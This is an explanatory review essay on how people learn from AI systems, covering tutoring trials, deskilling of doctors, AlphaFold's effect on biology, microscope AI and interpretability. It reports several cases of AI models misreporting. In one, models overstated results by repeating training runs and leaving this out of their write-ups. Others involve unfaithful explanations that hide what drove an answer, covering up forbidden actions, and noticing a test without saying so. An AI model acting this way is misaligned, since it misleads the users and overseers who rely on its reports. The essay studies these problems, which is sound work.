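The open chatbot harmed learning, probably because students asked it for answers. The guarded tutor avoided most of the harm, but its users did no better in the exam than students without AI, even though their practice scores had more than doubled. A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both tools successful. The tutor's instructions also included correct solutions and advice from teachers, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the difference came from withholding answers. Both tools used GPT-4, which often got the problems wrong. A current model would make fewer mistakes, but students could copy its answers just as easily.

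Students can learn more from a well-designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard had 194 physics students study one topic with a tutor and another in class. Half the students used the tutor for the first topic, and the other half used it for the second. The tutor presented one step at a time and had worked solutions written by the instructors. Students' median gain was more than twice as large with the tutor. The test came straight after the lesson, so it measured what students had understood but not how long they would remember it.

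In a 2026 trial, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, working with Anthropic, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz taken without AI, the assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the unassisted group 67 per cent. The assisted group did not finish its programming tasks significantly faster. Programmers who handed the work to the assistant mostly scored below 40 per cent, while those who asked it about concepts or had it explain its code scored 65 per cent or more. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better learners.

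### Learning from the machine or leaning on it

People seem to learn most when they have to do some of the thinking themselves. The Go players had to work out why a move was good and then play without the program. Brinkmann's participants had to solve each network alone after copying someone else's solution. Students with the open chatbot and programmers who delegated their work could skip this thinking. The Island Game shows that the difficulty also has to suit the learner, because people given a seven-clause rule by a program can be as unable to manage alone as people given the answer.

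Leaning on a machine is sometimes reasonable. For example, a programmer who will use a library once may prefer working code to a lesson. But it is a mistake to treat good work done with the machine as evidence of learning.

The studies also differ in whether the knowledge was new to everyone or only to the learner:

| Study | What people learned | New to | Random assignment? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
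| Professional Go | Moves and patterns found by programs | Humanity | No |
| Chess grandmasters | AlphaZero's plans | Probably humanity | No control group |
| Island Game | A strategy for disguised noughts and crosses | The learner | Yes |
| Circuits and pipes | Choosing the most informative test | The learner | Yes |
| Reward networks | Accepting early losses | The learner | Yes |
| Mathematics, physics and programming | Standard material | The learner | Yes |

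The randomised trials all taught things that some people already knew, so the evidence on new knowledge comes from studies without random assignment. This gap is serious because teachers of known material can choose a good order, anticipate mistakes and recognise a wrong explanation. Nobody could do this for the Go players in 2017, who had to find the lessons themselves.

Recent mathematics would be a good way to test both at once. Researchers could give one group of graduate students the model's proof about unit distances, a second group the shorter proof by the nine mathematicians, and a third only the statement of the theorem. All three groups would then work on related open problems without AI. If the first group did better than the third, they would have learned something from the model's proof. If the second group did better than the first, the difference would measure how much the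 human explanation added.

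## False understanding, lost skill and narrower research

Scientists are rarely tested on what they learn from AI systems, so they can easily misjudge how much they have learned. They may also lose skills they already had, or choose more of the questions that AI handles well. The evidence for these risks is uneven. Psychologists have found false understanding mostly in students and the general public, not in working scientists. One study suggests that doctors' performance can decline within months after they start using AI, but another, which lasted three years, found no decline. AI-assisted papers cover a slightly narrower range of topics than other papers, although AlphaFold led biologists to study proteins they had neglected.

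### Illusions of understanding

An illusion of understanding is a mistake about one's own understanding rather than about the world. Messeri and Crockett describe three such illusions that AI could encourage in research.

The *illusion of explanatory depth* is the belief that one can explain something better than one really can. It comes partly from living among experts. In one experiment, people said they understood a phenomenon better after learning that scientists understood it well, although they had no basis for saying so. People make a similar mistake after searching the internet, and students overestimate their knowledge after answering test questions with AI.

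Scientists can fall into this illusion by treating a model built for prediction as an account of what produces the data. Shintani gives a simple case from biochemistry. Suppose a drug attaches to a protein at a rate k₁ times its concentration L, and comes off at a rate k₂. Once the two processes balance, the share of the protein with drug attached is

share bound = k₁L / (k₁L + k₂)

Suppose one drug has k₁ and k₂ both equal to 1, and another has both equal to 10. When L is 1, each drug is attached to half the protein. The two also match at every other concentration, because the share depends only on the ratio of k₁ to k₂. But the first drug stays attached ten times as long, which could decide whether it works as a medicine. A model could therefore predict the share perfectly and still leave a chemist with the wrong idea of how the drug behaves. A chemist who understands why the two drugs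 match will know to measure them before attachment and detachment balance.

The *illusion of exploratory breadth* is researchers' belief that they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit the available tools. In Messeri and Crockett's example, which predates the current AI boom, social scientists who began running studies online came to rely more on questionnaires and less on watching what people do, because questionnaires are easy to put on a web page. AI could similarly lead researchers to favour questions that come with large sets of numerical data.

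The *illusion of objectivity* is the belief that an AI system has no point of view, or that it can represent everyone's. Some researchers have proposed replacing human participants in psychology experiments with language models, which can answer hundreds of questions without tiring. They hope the models will represent a wider range of people than the usual volunteers. But a model's answers depend on its training text and its developers' choices. If a group has written little of the training text, the model may give outsiders' ideas about the group instead of the group's own views.

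Messeri and Crockett don't expect better models to solve this, because people may trust a more convincing system even more. They also cite experiments in which people preferred simple, quantitative explanations. Such explanations can give people a false sense of understanding. Georgescu adds that AI tools can combine hundreds of very different sources, and that the more sources they combine, the harder it is for a scientist to trace how the evidence led to the conclusion.

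These are good reasons to expect illusions, but Messeri and Crockett did not measure how often scientists have them. The Riemann proof is some evidence against that expectation. Kevin Buzzard and Levent Alpöge both acknowledged how much of it they didn't understand, so neither confused a checked proof with an understood one.

A surprising result can also make people aware of what they don't understand. Georgescu describes a 1953 simulation in which Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou modelled a chain of weights joined by springs. They expected the energy to spread evenly along the chain, but it spread out, came back and spread out again. Physicists later discovered solitons, waves that keep their shape as they travel, partly by trying to explain this. An illusion of understanding is probably more likely when a machine gives the answer people expected and explains it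 fluently.

### Unfaithful explanations and overstated results

A model's explanation is unfaithful if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed language models multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. They wrote plausible arguments for A and almost never mentioned the pattern. In a 2025 test, Anthropic researchers included hints about the answers in the questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Both tests used older models, so current rates may be different.

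An unfaithful explanation can still teach something true. Anthropic's researchers also traced how an older Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. This was not what the network had done, but it is a good lesson in addition. A reader can check that lesson without knowing anything about the network, which is much harder to do with a model's explanation of why it expects a drug to work.

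Models can also mislead people about how good a result is. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new way of training language models, giving each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. Epoch compared their methods with a recently published human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5's achieved no real improvement.

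Both models nevertheless reported better results than their methods justified, because they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs. The best of ten runs will score about 51.5 on average, so reporting only that run makes the method look like an improvement. Both models' working notes refer to this effect. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its repeats.

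The write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or came from earlier work. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue but left out what a reader most needed to know. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably seen in training, and didn't mention where the idea came from.

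This evidence comes from one task and a handful of models, and human researchers also report their luckiest runs. Owen and Bye could read the models' notes and find the repeated runs, which most readers of human papers can't do. But they had to check every result by hand, and someone who read only the write-ups could have believed in a discovery that didn't exist.

### How far computer checking helps

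In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can catch the most serious kind of overstatement, a claim to have proved a theorem when the proof has a gap. Lean will reject the proof however well the model writes. But it doesn't check the text around the proof, where a model can still exaggerate how new its method is, fail to cite earlier work or explain poorly why the theorem holds. The model can also make a hard step look routine, as Tao fears.

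Laboratory science has no equivalent of Lean because scientific claims depend on facts about the world as well as logic. A program can recalculate the accuracy of Goodfire's simple Alzheimer's model from the same data. But that wouldn't reveal whether the laboratory stored the patients' blood differently from everyone else's, which might have changed the lengths of the DNA fragments. Someone would have to check the records or collect new samples.

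Blind prediction contests probably come closest. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) describes one that has run every two years since 1994. Teams predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and the organisers compare the predictions with those structures. AlphaFold's success was convincing because its developers could not have fitted the program to the answers. But the contest depends on laboratories to supply those answers, and it tests predictions rather than explanations.

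A similar division exists within AI research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that agents have made progress on narrow tasks where success is easy to verify, but much of the field's work is not like that.

### Doctors before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one is a standard measure of quality. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

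Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced this software in late 2021. The clinics used the software on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare how the same 19 doctors worked without it, before and after they got used to it. All the doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

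| Period | Software | Examinations with an adenoma found | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three months before AI | Off | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after AI | Off | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after AI | On | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |

Without the software, the rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The rate was still significantly lower after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. They suggest that the doctors came to rely on the software and were less focused and motivated without it. Earlier experiments offer some support for this. Doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they used AI, and doctors reading breast scans found fewer cancers when they expected help from a computer.

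The study has a serious weakness, however. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, even at the same age and sex, and the doctors may have been busier. The third row of the table shows that even with the software, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived. These changes could explain that result, but so could a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for.

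Other details call for caution. The fall was uneven. The five women among the doctors account for about two-thirds of the missing detections, and the fall among the 14 men was not statistically significant. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. To rule out other effects of time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much over such a short period. If that is right, the doctors probably paid less attention rather than forgetting how to recognise an adenoma, and they might recover quickly if they stopped using the software.

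*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill this way, and calls the Polish result an early signal. The strongest evidence against such a loss is a study by Okumura and colleagues, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes. It followed doctors at one hospital for three years, using more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies, and found no decline in their performance when they worked without AI. Doctors who started out finding adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients got better, even without the software. Those who started below that rate neither improved significantly nor got worse.

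The longer period is an advantage, but this study covered only one hospital, and some of the researchers had helped to develop the software. Still, it shows that a decline is not inevitable. It also suggests that people who are already good at a task may learn more from AI than those who need the most help. A skilled doctor may be able to work out why the software marked a spot, while a weaker one may just look at the spot.

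### Beginners who never learn the skill

An expert who relies on AI already has years of practice, but a beginner who does may never acquire the skill. In Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin's experiment, programmers who learned a new software library with an AI assistant did worse on a later quiz than those who learned without one. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is worrying because programmers need that skill to check what an AI system writes. The group without AI ran into more errors while working and had to fix them, which may be how they learned.

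The quiz came soon after the task, so we don't know how long the gap lasted. Beginners may not have to avoid AI altogether. The programmers who asked it for explanations did much better than those who delegated the work to it, and withholding answers removed most of the harm in the Turkish school trial.

Mathematicians have often learned by getting stuck. Timothy Gowers learned from his failed attempt on Fermat's Last Theorem as a boy, and Terence Tao from struggling through Jean Bourgain's papers. Doctoral training partly depends on this struggle. A supervisor gives a student a small open problem, and by solving it the student produces a paper and learns how to do research. A student can now get a proof from a language model and skip the learning. Universities could apply Tao's proposed rule and award a degree only to students who can give an expert-level talk on the result. This would catch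 students who understand nothing, but it wouldn't give those who do understand the result the experience of searching for an idea for months and finding it.

According to *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, if AI gives people less reason to build their own expertise, each of them may save time, but society could lose the knowledge it needs for deeper progress. The paper cites an economic model of this process by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, rather than evidence that it has happened.

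Some evidence links AI to fewer places for beginners. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, found that research teams using AI had 1.99 junior scientists on average, compared with 2.89 in other teams. The number of established scientists differed much less, at 3.58 in teams using AI and 4.01 in others. Juniors who used AI were more likely to become project leaders, and did so 1.37 years sooner. But leading a project measures career success and doesn't establish what they can do without AI.

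### Whether AI narrows research

Hao and colleagues mainly studied how AI affects science as a whole. They examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Using a language model to analyse titles and abstracts, they identified about 311,000 papers that used AI, or 0.75 per cent of the total. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations.

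To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another language model to turn each paper into a list of 768 numbers. One can treat these numbers as coordinates, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. For a batch of n papers at positions p₁ to pₙ, they calculated

c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n

extent = the largest distance from c to any pᵢ

Here c is the centre of the batch, and the extent is the distance from c to the farthest paper. The typical extent was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for other papers. A single unusual paper can greatly change the extent, but AI research was also more concentrated by a second measure, based on the spread of all the papers.

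Research probably narrows because AI papers cluster in areas where a lot of data already exists. A topic's popularity and funding priority made almost no difference. Questions with little data, such as how some natural phenomena first arose, could get less attention. Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper were 22 per cent less likely to engage with one another. They call these groups "lonely crowds", in which many researchers work on the same popular problem without building on each other's results.

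AI users have a very large advantage in papers and citations, while the difference in range is under 5 per cent. AI may not have caused either difference. Ambitious scientists with large budgets may be more likely to adopt AI and would have published more anyway. The advantage persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Their method also misses any use of AI that a paper's title and abstract don't mention.

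The narrowing is also a difference between papers that use AI and papers that don't, not a decline over time. Suppose scientists write 100 papers on ten topics, and AI lets them write ten more, all on one of those topics. The AI papers are narrow, but science still covers ten topics. Its range shrinks only if scientists write AI papers instead of papers on other subjects. This may well happen, given how much AI use helps scientists' careers, but Hao and colleagues' comparison doesn't show that it has. The comparison also doesn't show an illusion of exploratory breadth, since scientists may know that they are choosing the easier questions.

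### How AlphaFold changed what biologists study

AlphaFold is a better test because its predictions became available suddenly, in July 2021, and researchers can compare proteins that it affected differently. Most proteins had no known structure before then, because working one out by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more.

Hill and Stein compared research on proteins that already had an experimental structure with research on proteins that didn't. AlphaFold gave biologists much more new information about the proteins without one. After its release, basic research on those proteins rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to the others. This is the strongest evidence that AI can widen what scientists study. Early drug research showed no similar shift, although it may take longer to respond.

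AlphaFold also didn't replace experiments. Hill and Stein found that laboratories kept producing structures at about the same rate and used AlphaFold's predictions to help interpret their measurements. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) reports that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold came out. The change was concentrated in studies that cited AlphaFold and in proteins for which it made confident predictions.

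Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, reached a less favourable conclusion from data on about 530,000 proteins. They measured how much of each protein AlphaFold could predict with confidence. For proteins it could predict completely, its release raised the number of new experimental structures by 41 per cent. But this growth came from further work on proteins that already had a structure. The number of proteins solved for the first time didn't rise, and those that were solved tended to be close relatives of proteins with known structures. Structures with new folds became less common.

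Hill and Stein's findings can be reconciled with Mohnen and Gans's because the two studies measured different things. Hill and Stein's 15 to 40 per cent refers to papers about a protein, such as studies of what it does or which diseases it affects, while Mohnen and Gans counted experimental structures. A biologist can use AlphaFold's prediction to study a neglected protein without determining its structure in the laboratory, so AlphaFold may have widened biology as a whole while drawing structural experiments towards familiar proteins. Sun and colleagues' findings are harder to reconcile with Mohnen and Gans's. Both studies counted experimental structures, but Sun and colleagues found the shift towards novel proteins mainly where AlphaFold's predictions were good, which is where Mohnen and Gans found no rise in first structures.

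The experiments supply data for the next generation of AI. A laboratory that solves the structure of a very unusual protein pays the full cost, while much of the benefit may go to whoever trains a later model. Mohnen and Gans warn that if laboratories avoid such proteins, later models will be trained more on familiar regions and less on unexplored ones.

Other machines have led people to try a wider range of approaches. Professional Go players began playing more new moves after superhuman programs appeared, and mathematicians used number systems of growing size on several problems after OpenAI's unit distance proof. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* argues that AI agents could do this routinely by testing far more possible theories than people have time to consider. It gives the example of Denario, a system of several agents that found hidden symmetries in certain theories of gravity.

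The same paper warns that research methods will become less varied if many groups consult the same models. Most of Hao and colleagues' data come from before the spread of language models, so they offer little evidence about this. Huang's experiment with the sum-product conjecture is a small hint of it, because all seven correct disproofs used number systems of growing size. Growing number systems may just be the natural approach, since the human disproof used them too. But if there is another good approach, seven mathematicians who each asked the model would not have learned of it.

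## Learning from a model instead of letting it act

Some AI safety researchers think that using powerful AI to teach people could be safer than letting it make decisions. An AI agent, a system that takes actions such as running programs or operating equipment, can do damage before anyone notices a mistake. If people study what a system has learned and then act themselves, they have a chance to reject its bad ideas. Learning from a model in this way has worked on a small scale in chess and perhaps in Alzheimer's research. But nobody can yet read most of what a general-purpose model has learned, and a model that explains itself can mislead the people it teaches.

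### Microscope AI

In 2019 Chris Olah led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described Olah's thinking that year in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, with a warning that the post was Hubinger's own interpretation. Olah thought people worried about AI had accepted too easily that someone must build agents. His alternative was microscope AI, a name that his colleague Nick Cammarata coined. Hubinger restated it in 2020 as two steps:

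1. Train a model to predict some data, and use interpretability tools (tools for examining a network's internals) to check that it isn't searching for ways to achieve a goal.
2. Use the same tools to find out what the model has learned about the data, and let people decide what to do with that knowledge.

Olah used Google Translate to explain the idea. People normally give it a sentence and get a translation back. With a microscope, they could instead look up everything the network had learned about language while being trained to translate.

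Goodfire's Alzheimer's work roughly followed this pattern, because it turned something a model had learned into a measurement that people can make without the model.

For microscope AI to replace agents more widely, four things have to be true:

- People can read the model.
- What it has learned is simple enough for people to learn too.
- The model doesn't pursue goals of its own.
- People who learn from a model can compete with people who let one act.

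### How much of a model people can read

Olah believed that researchers could eventually translate a whole network into code that people can understand, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel. He had noticed that a better image-recognition network had clearer concepts than an older one. He expected this trend to continue until models reached roughly human ability, after which their concepts would stay clear but become alien to people.

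The companies that tried hardest to understand whole models have since lowered their ambitions. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had hoped for something like an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's workings. Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering in 2025, as it explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but that this has proved difficult. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

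Besides difficulty, Lindsey cites the need for ways to monitor models' internal activity now, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The decision therefore doesn't show that a full account is impossible, but it does suggest that people shouldn't base a safety plan on having one soon.

Cammarata is much more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers had come to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, partly because one famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks they mostly mistook related concepts for unrelated ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Cammarata estimates that, when positive and negative activity are counted separately, about 90 per cent of neurons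 in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, provide some support. They looked at what makes neurons active and what neurons add to a model's output, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases.

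Others are unconvinced. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of leading models' inner workings.

Hilton and Cammarata are probably measuring different things. Two neighbouring layers of 10,000 neurons each can have 100 million connections. Someone could know what each of the 20,000 neurons does and still not know how the connections combine them to produce an answer. A scientist who wants to learn a new principle usually needs to understand how the neurons combine, so Cammarata's figure, even if correct, covers only the first part of what the scientist needs.

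Researchers also need to check that an explanation isn't an artefact of their method. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a study in which a brain scanner seemed to detect social emotions in a dead salmon, because nobody had corrected for the number of comparisons. They point out that several popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing that could be explained. Running the same method on a random network takes little effort, and a biologist should want to see the result before spending years on a surprising feature.

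### Knowledge that people can hold in their heads

A translation as long as the Linux kernel would have tens of millions of lines, more than the original code for the Riemann proof and too many for anyone to learn. But people rarely need everything a model has learned. The fragment-length finding, for example, fits in a sentence. A translation's length is a smaller problem than finding the few lines worth learning.

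Even the researchers who extracted AlphaZero's concepts had trouble describing them, which gives some support to Olah's guess about alien concepts. The grandmasters still seem to have learned something, so an alien concept may still be teachable.

*Agentic-imodels* (2026) adapts interpretable statistical models so that AI agents, rather than people, can read them easily. It tests readability on language models and leaves open how well the scores carry over to people. Such models could be useful for analysing data, and Olah allowed that an automated system might use a microscope's insights. But if an agent reads the model and then acts, people are trusting an agent again, which microscope AI was supposed to avoid.

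### Predictors and goals

Predicting people well can require some of the same reasoning that an agent uses, so a model that only predicts is not necessarily harmless. For example, a model predicts a grandmaster's next move better if it looks for good moves. Such a model searches for ways to win at chess, even though its only task is prediction.

Searching for someone else's best move is different from having a goal of one's own, but a tool that inspects the network would have to tell the two apart. Hubinger considered it an open question whether there is a sensible line between them. A model could also start pursuing a goal and hiding it before the tools were good enough to detect this.

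The concern depends a lot on the model. Evo 2 learned to predict DNA, and there is no evidence that it pursues a goal. AlphaZero pursues one, but only on a chessboard. Today's most capable language models are further from Olah's proposal, because developers also train them to complete tasks. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People can still study the internals of such models, but they can't assume they are looking at a passive record of the data.

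### Competing with systems that act

Olah thought microscopes would probably lose to agents. An agent can try something, see what happens and try again much faster than a person who has to understand each step first. He thought microscopes might still have a chance if the field changed direction, or if one group of developers was far enough ahead to go slowly.

Hubinger thought the outcome would depend on the kind of decision. A government deciding whether to build a power station can let experts study a model for months. A program that controls a robot's fingers has to respond many times a second, so nobody can study each response.

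The evidence so far mostly favours letting a model act over learning from it. Professional Go players closed only about 30 per cent of the gap to superhuman programs in the opening, so someone who copied a program's moves would still beat them easily. In mathematics, GPT-5.5 Pro could disprove the sum-product conjecture in most attempts without help from the people who had learned the same idea.

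Mathematicians can wait to understand why a theorem is true, because it does no harm in the meantime. A company that defends computer networks may have only hours to respond to an attack. Microscope AI is therefore more realistic for science than for most commercial or military uses, where rivals who don't wait will have an advantage.

### Letting the model do the teaching

If a network is too hard to read, a language model can describe it in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a pair of models to do this. The first turns a list of activations h into a short text. The second sees only the text and tries to rebuild the list, giving ĥ. Training reduces the error

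‖h − ĥ‖²

If a description leaves out something important, the second model can't rebuild the activations accurately, so training makes the descriptions more informative. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes internally represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its written output. Other methods supported these findings.

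However, the training doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions. The two models could in principle develop a code in which "harbour" stands for something unrelated to ships. The text would still look like English, so a reader would misunderstand it. Lindsey says Anthropic already bases monitors on tools that translate activity into text, but that they aren't reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

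*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes going further and having the model teach people about itself. In *agentic interpretability*, the model holds a long conversation with a person, keeps track of what the person knows and offers help without waiting for a question. The person gradually learns to predict how the model behaves.

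For example, a chess model could detect that a player understands sacrifices but not slow positional plans. It would then choose puzzles slightly beyond what the player can do alone, answer questions and make the next puzzles harder. Kim and colleagues would measure learning by giving the player new positions and counting how often the player correctly says whether the model's concept applies.

Conversation with the model could solve a problem with the grandmaster study, whose players couldn't ask what a puzzle was for. But Kim and colleagues describe hypothetical examples rather than trials, and conversations are hard to test because every learner takes them in a different direction. Their measure also tests whether people understand the model rather than its subject. Someone who learned to predict every judgement of a biased medical model would get a perfect score but know less about medicine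 than before.

### What the teacher leaves out

A person who inspects a network directly can look at any part of it, but in a conversation the model chooses what to bring up, and the learner may not know enough to ask about the rest. Kim and colleagues accept that their conversational approach gives up completeness. They recommend direct inspection when the stakes are high and the model might be deceptive.

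A selection of true facts can mislead badly. Suppose a drug worked in ten trials and failed in ten others, and the model describes only five of the successes. Five trials picked at random would all be successes less than 2 per cent of the time, so a learner who takes these five for a fair sample will conclude that the drug nearly always works, although every statement was accurate. The models' write-ups in Epoch AI's experiment had a similar fault.

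A model can also leave things out without intending to deceive. As Kim and colleagues note, models often can't explain why they do well at one task and badly at another, just as most people speak their first language fluently but can't explain its grammar.

To catch a deceptive teacher, they suggest switching off parts of the network while the model explains what it is doing, and looking for places where the explanation doesn't match the effect. This is a good idea, but it depends on how well people can interpret the network. In 2025 they also saw a limited period when models were still largely cooperative. The incidents Lindsey describes suggest that this period may be ending.

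### When the learner cannot check

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described a problem they called *eliciting latent knowledge*. It arises when a model's internal activity contains the answer to a question, but people can't check the answer for themselves.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that holds a diamond, with a camera pointed at it. A model learns to predict what the camera will show. A thief then takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. The camera picture looks normal, but the model has learned enough about the vault to represent the theft internally. The owner wants to train a second program, a reporter, to read the model's activity and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?"

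The owner can train the reporter only on cases where people know the right answer. Two very different reporters would pass:

| Situation | Reporter that gives the model's own conclusion | Reporter that predicts what a person would conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond present, picture normal | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Diamond gone, picture shows an empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| Diamond gone, photograph in front of the lens | "No" | "Yes" |

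The reporters differ only in the last row. The owner can't correctly label such a case for training, because the owner would be fooled too. More examples of the first two kinds don't help, since both reporters already get them right. A scientist who learns from a model far ahead of the field is in the same position as the owner. The model may have learned to give the answers that experts would accept, which doesn't help the scientist where the experts are wrong.

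Researchers have tried to avoid relying on human labels. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues searched a language model's activity for a direction that gives consistent answers. If p is the probability the direction assigns to a statement and q is the probability it assigns to the statement's opposite, they minimise

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises assigning ½ to both. Truth satisfies both conditions, since a statement and its opposite can't both be true. The method was fairly good at finding the right answers to ordinary questions. But Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that many other things also satisfy the conditions. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to the text, the method could detect her opinion instead of the truth.

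Another approach is to let two models argue. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two language models read a story and argued for different answers to questions about it. People who hadn't read the story then answered 88 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 60 per cent for people who had no help. That is encouraging, but the people could see which quotations from the story were genuine. They may have no similar way to check arguments about a new theory of a disease.

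Mathematics is the exception, because Lean can stop a model from teaching people a false theorem, whatever the model's motives.

### Persuasive teachers

People who can't check a claim often judge it by how convincing the argument is. Suppose half the claims a student hears are true, and the student is convinced by 90 per cent of arguments for true claims and 30 per cent of arguments for false ones. Then 75 per cent of the claims the student accepts are true. A very persuasive teacher might convince the student 95 per cent of the time, whether the claim is true or false. Only half the claims the student accepts would then be true, so being convinced would no longer help the student tell true claims from false ones.

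*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. In earlier experiments with almost 77,000 people, Hackenburg's group found that the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

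Persuading someone to donate is different from teaching them chemistry, although a good teacher also has to change minds. Ordinary training may reward persuasion by accident. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human approval, then asked people to judge the answers within a few minutes. On difficult reading questions, the training didn't make the models more accurate, but people accepted wrong answers much more often, even though nobody had asked the models to mislead them. Developers who want models to teach well would do better to reward what learners can later do without the model than how satisfied learners are with the explanation.

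### HAWK and hazardous knowledge

Microscope AI stops the machine from acting, but people can still use what they learn from it to do harm, even if the machine teaches them honestly.

A mild recent example comes from cryptography. A digital signature lets a computer confirm who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced that researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in it. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK had already passed many stages of the selection, according to *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse*, but its designers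 withdrew it the day after the announcement.

Cryptographers measure strength in bits, where n bits means an attacker needs about 2ⁿ steps. The attack roughly halved the number of bits. For a scheme with 128 bits, that would reduce the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer. Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, explains that doubling the key size could repair HAWK in theory, but would make it less efficient, and efficiency was the main reason to want it.

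Publishing was the right choice because nobody had deployed HAWK, and the US might have made it a standard if the researchers had kept quiet. Green points out that the attack used tools experts already knew and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Another group with a similar model could therefore have found it, so secrecy wouldn't have protected anyone for long. Publication also let experts work out which other schemes were affected. Green says the attack doesn't carry over to Falcon, a related scheme that is being standardized.

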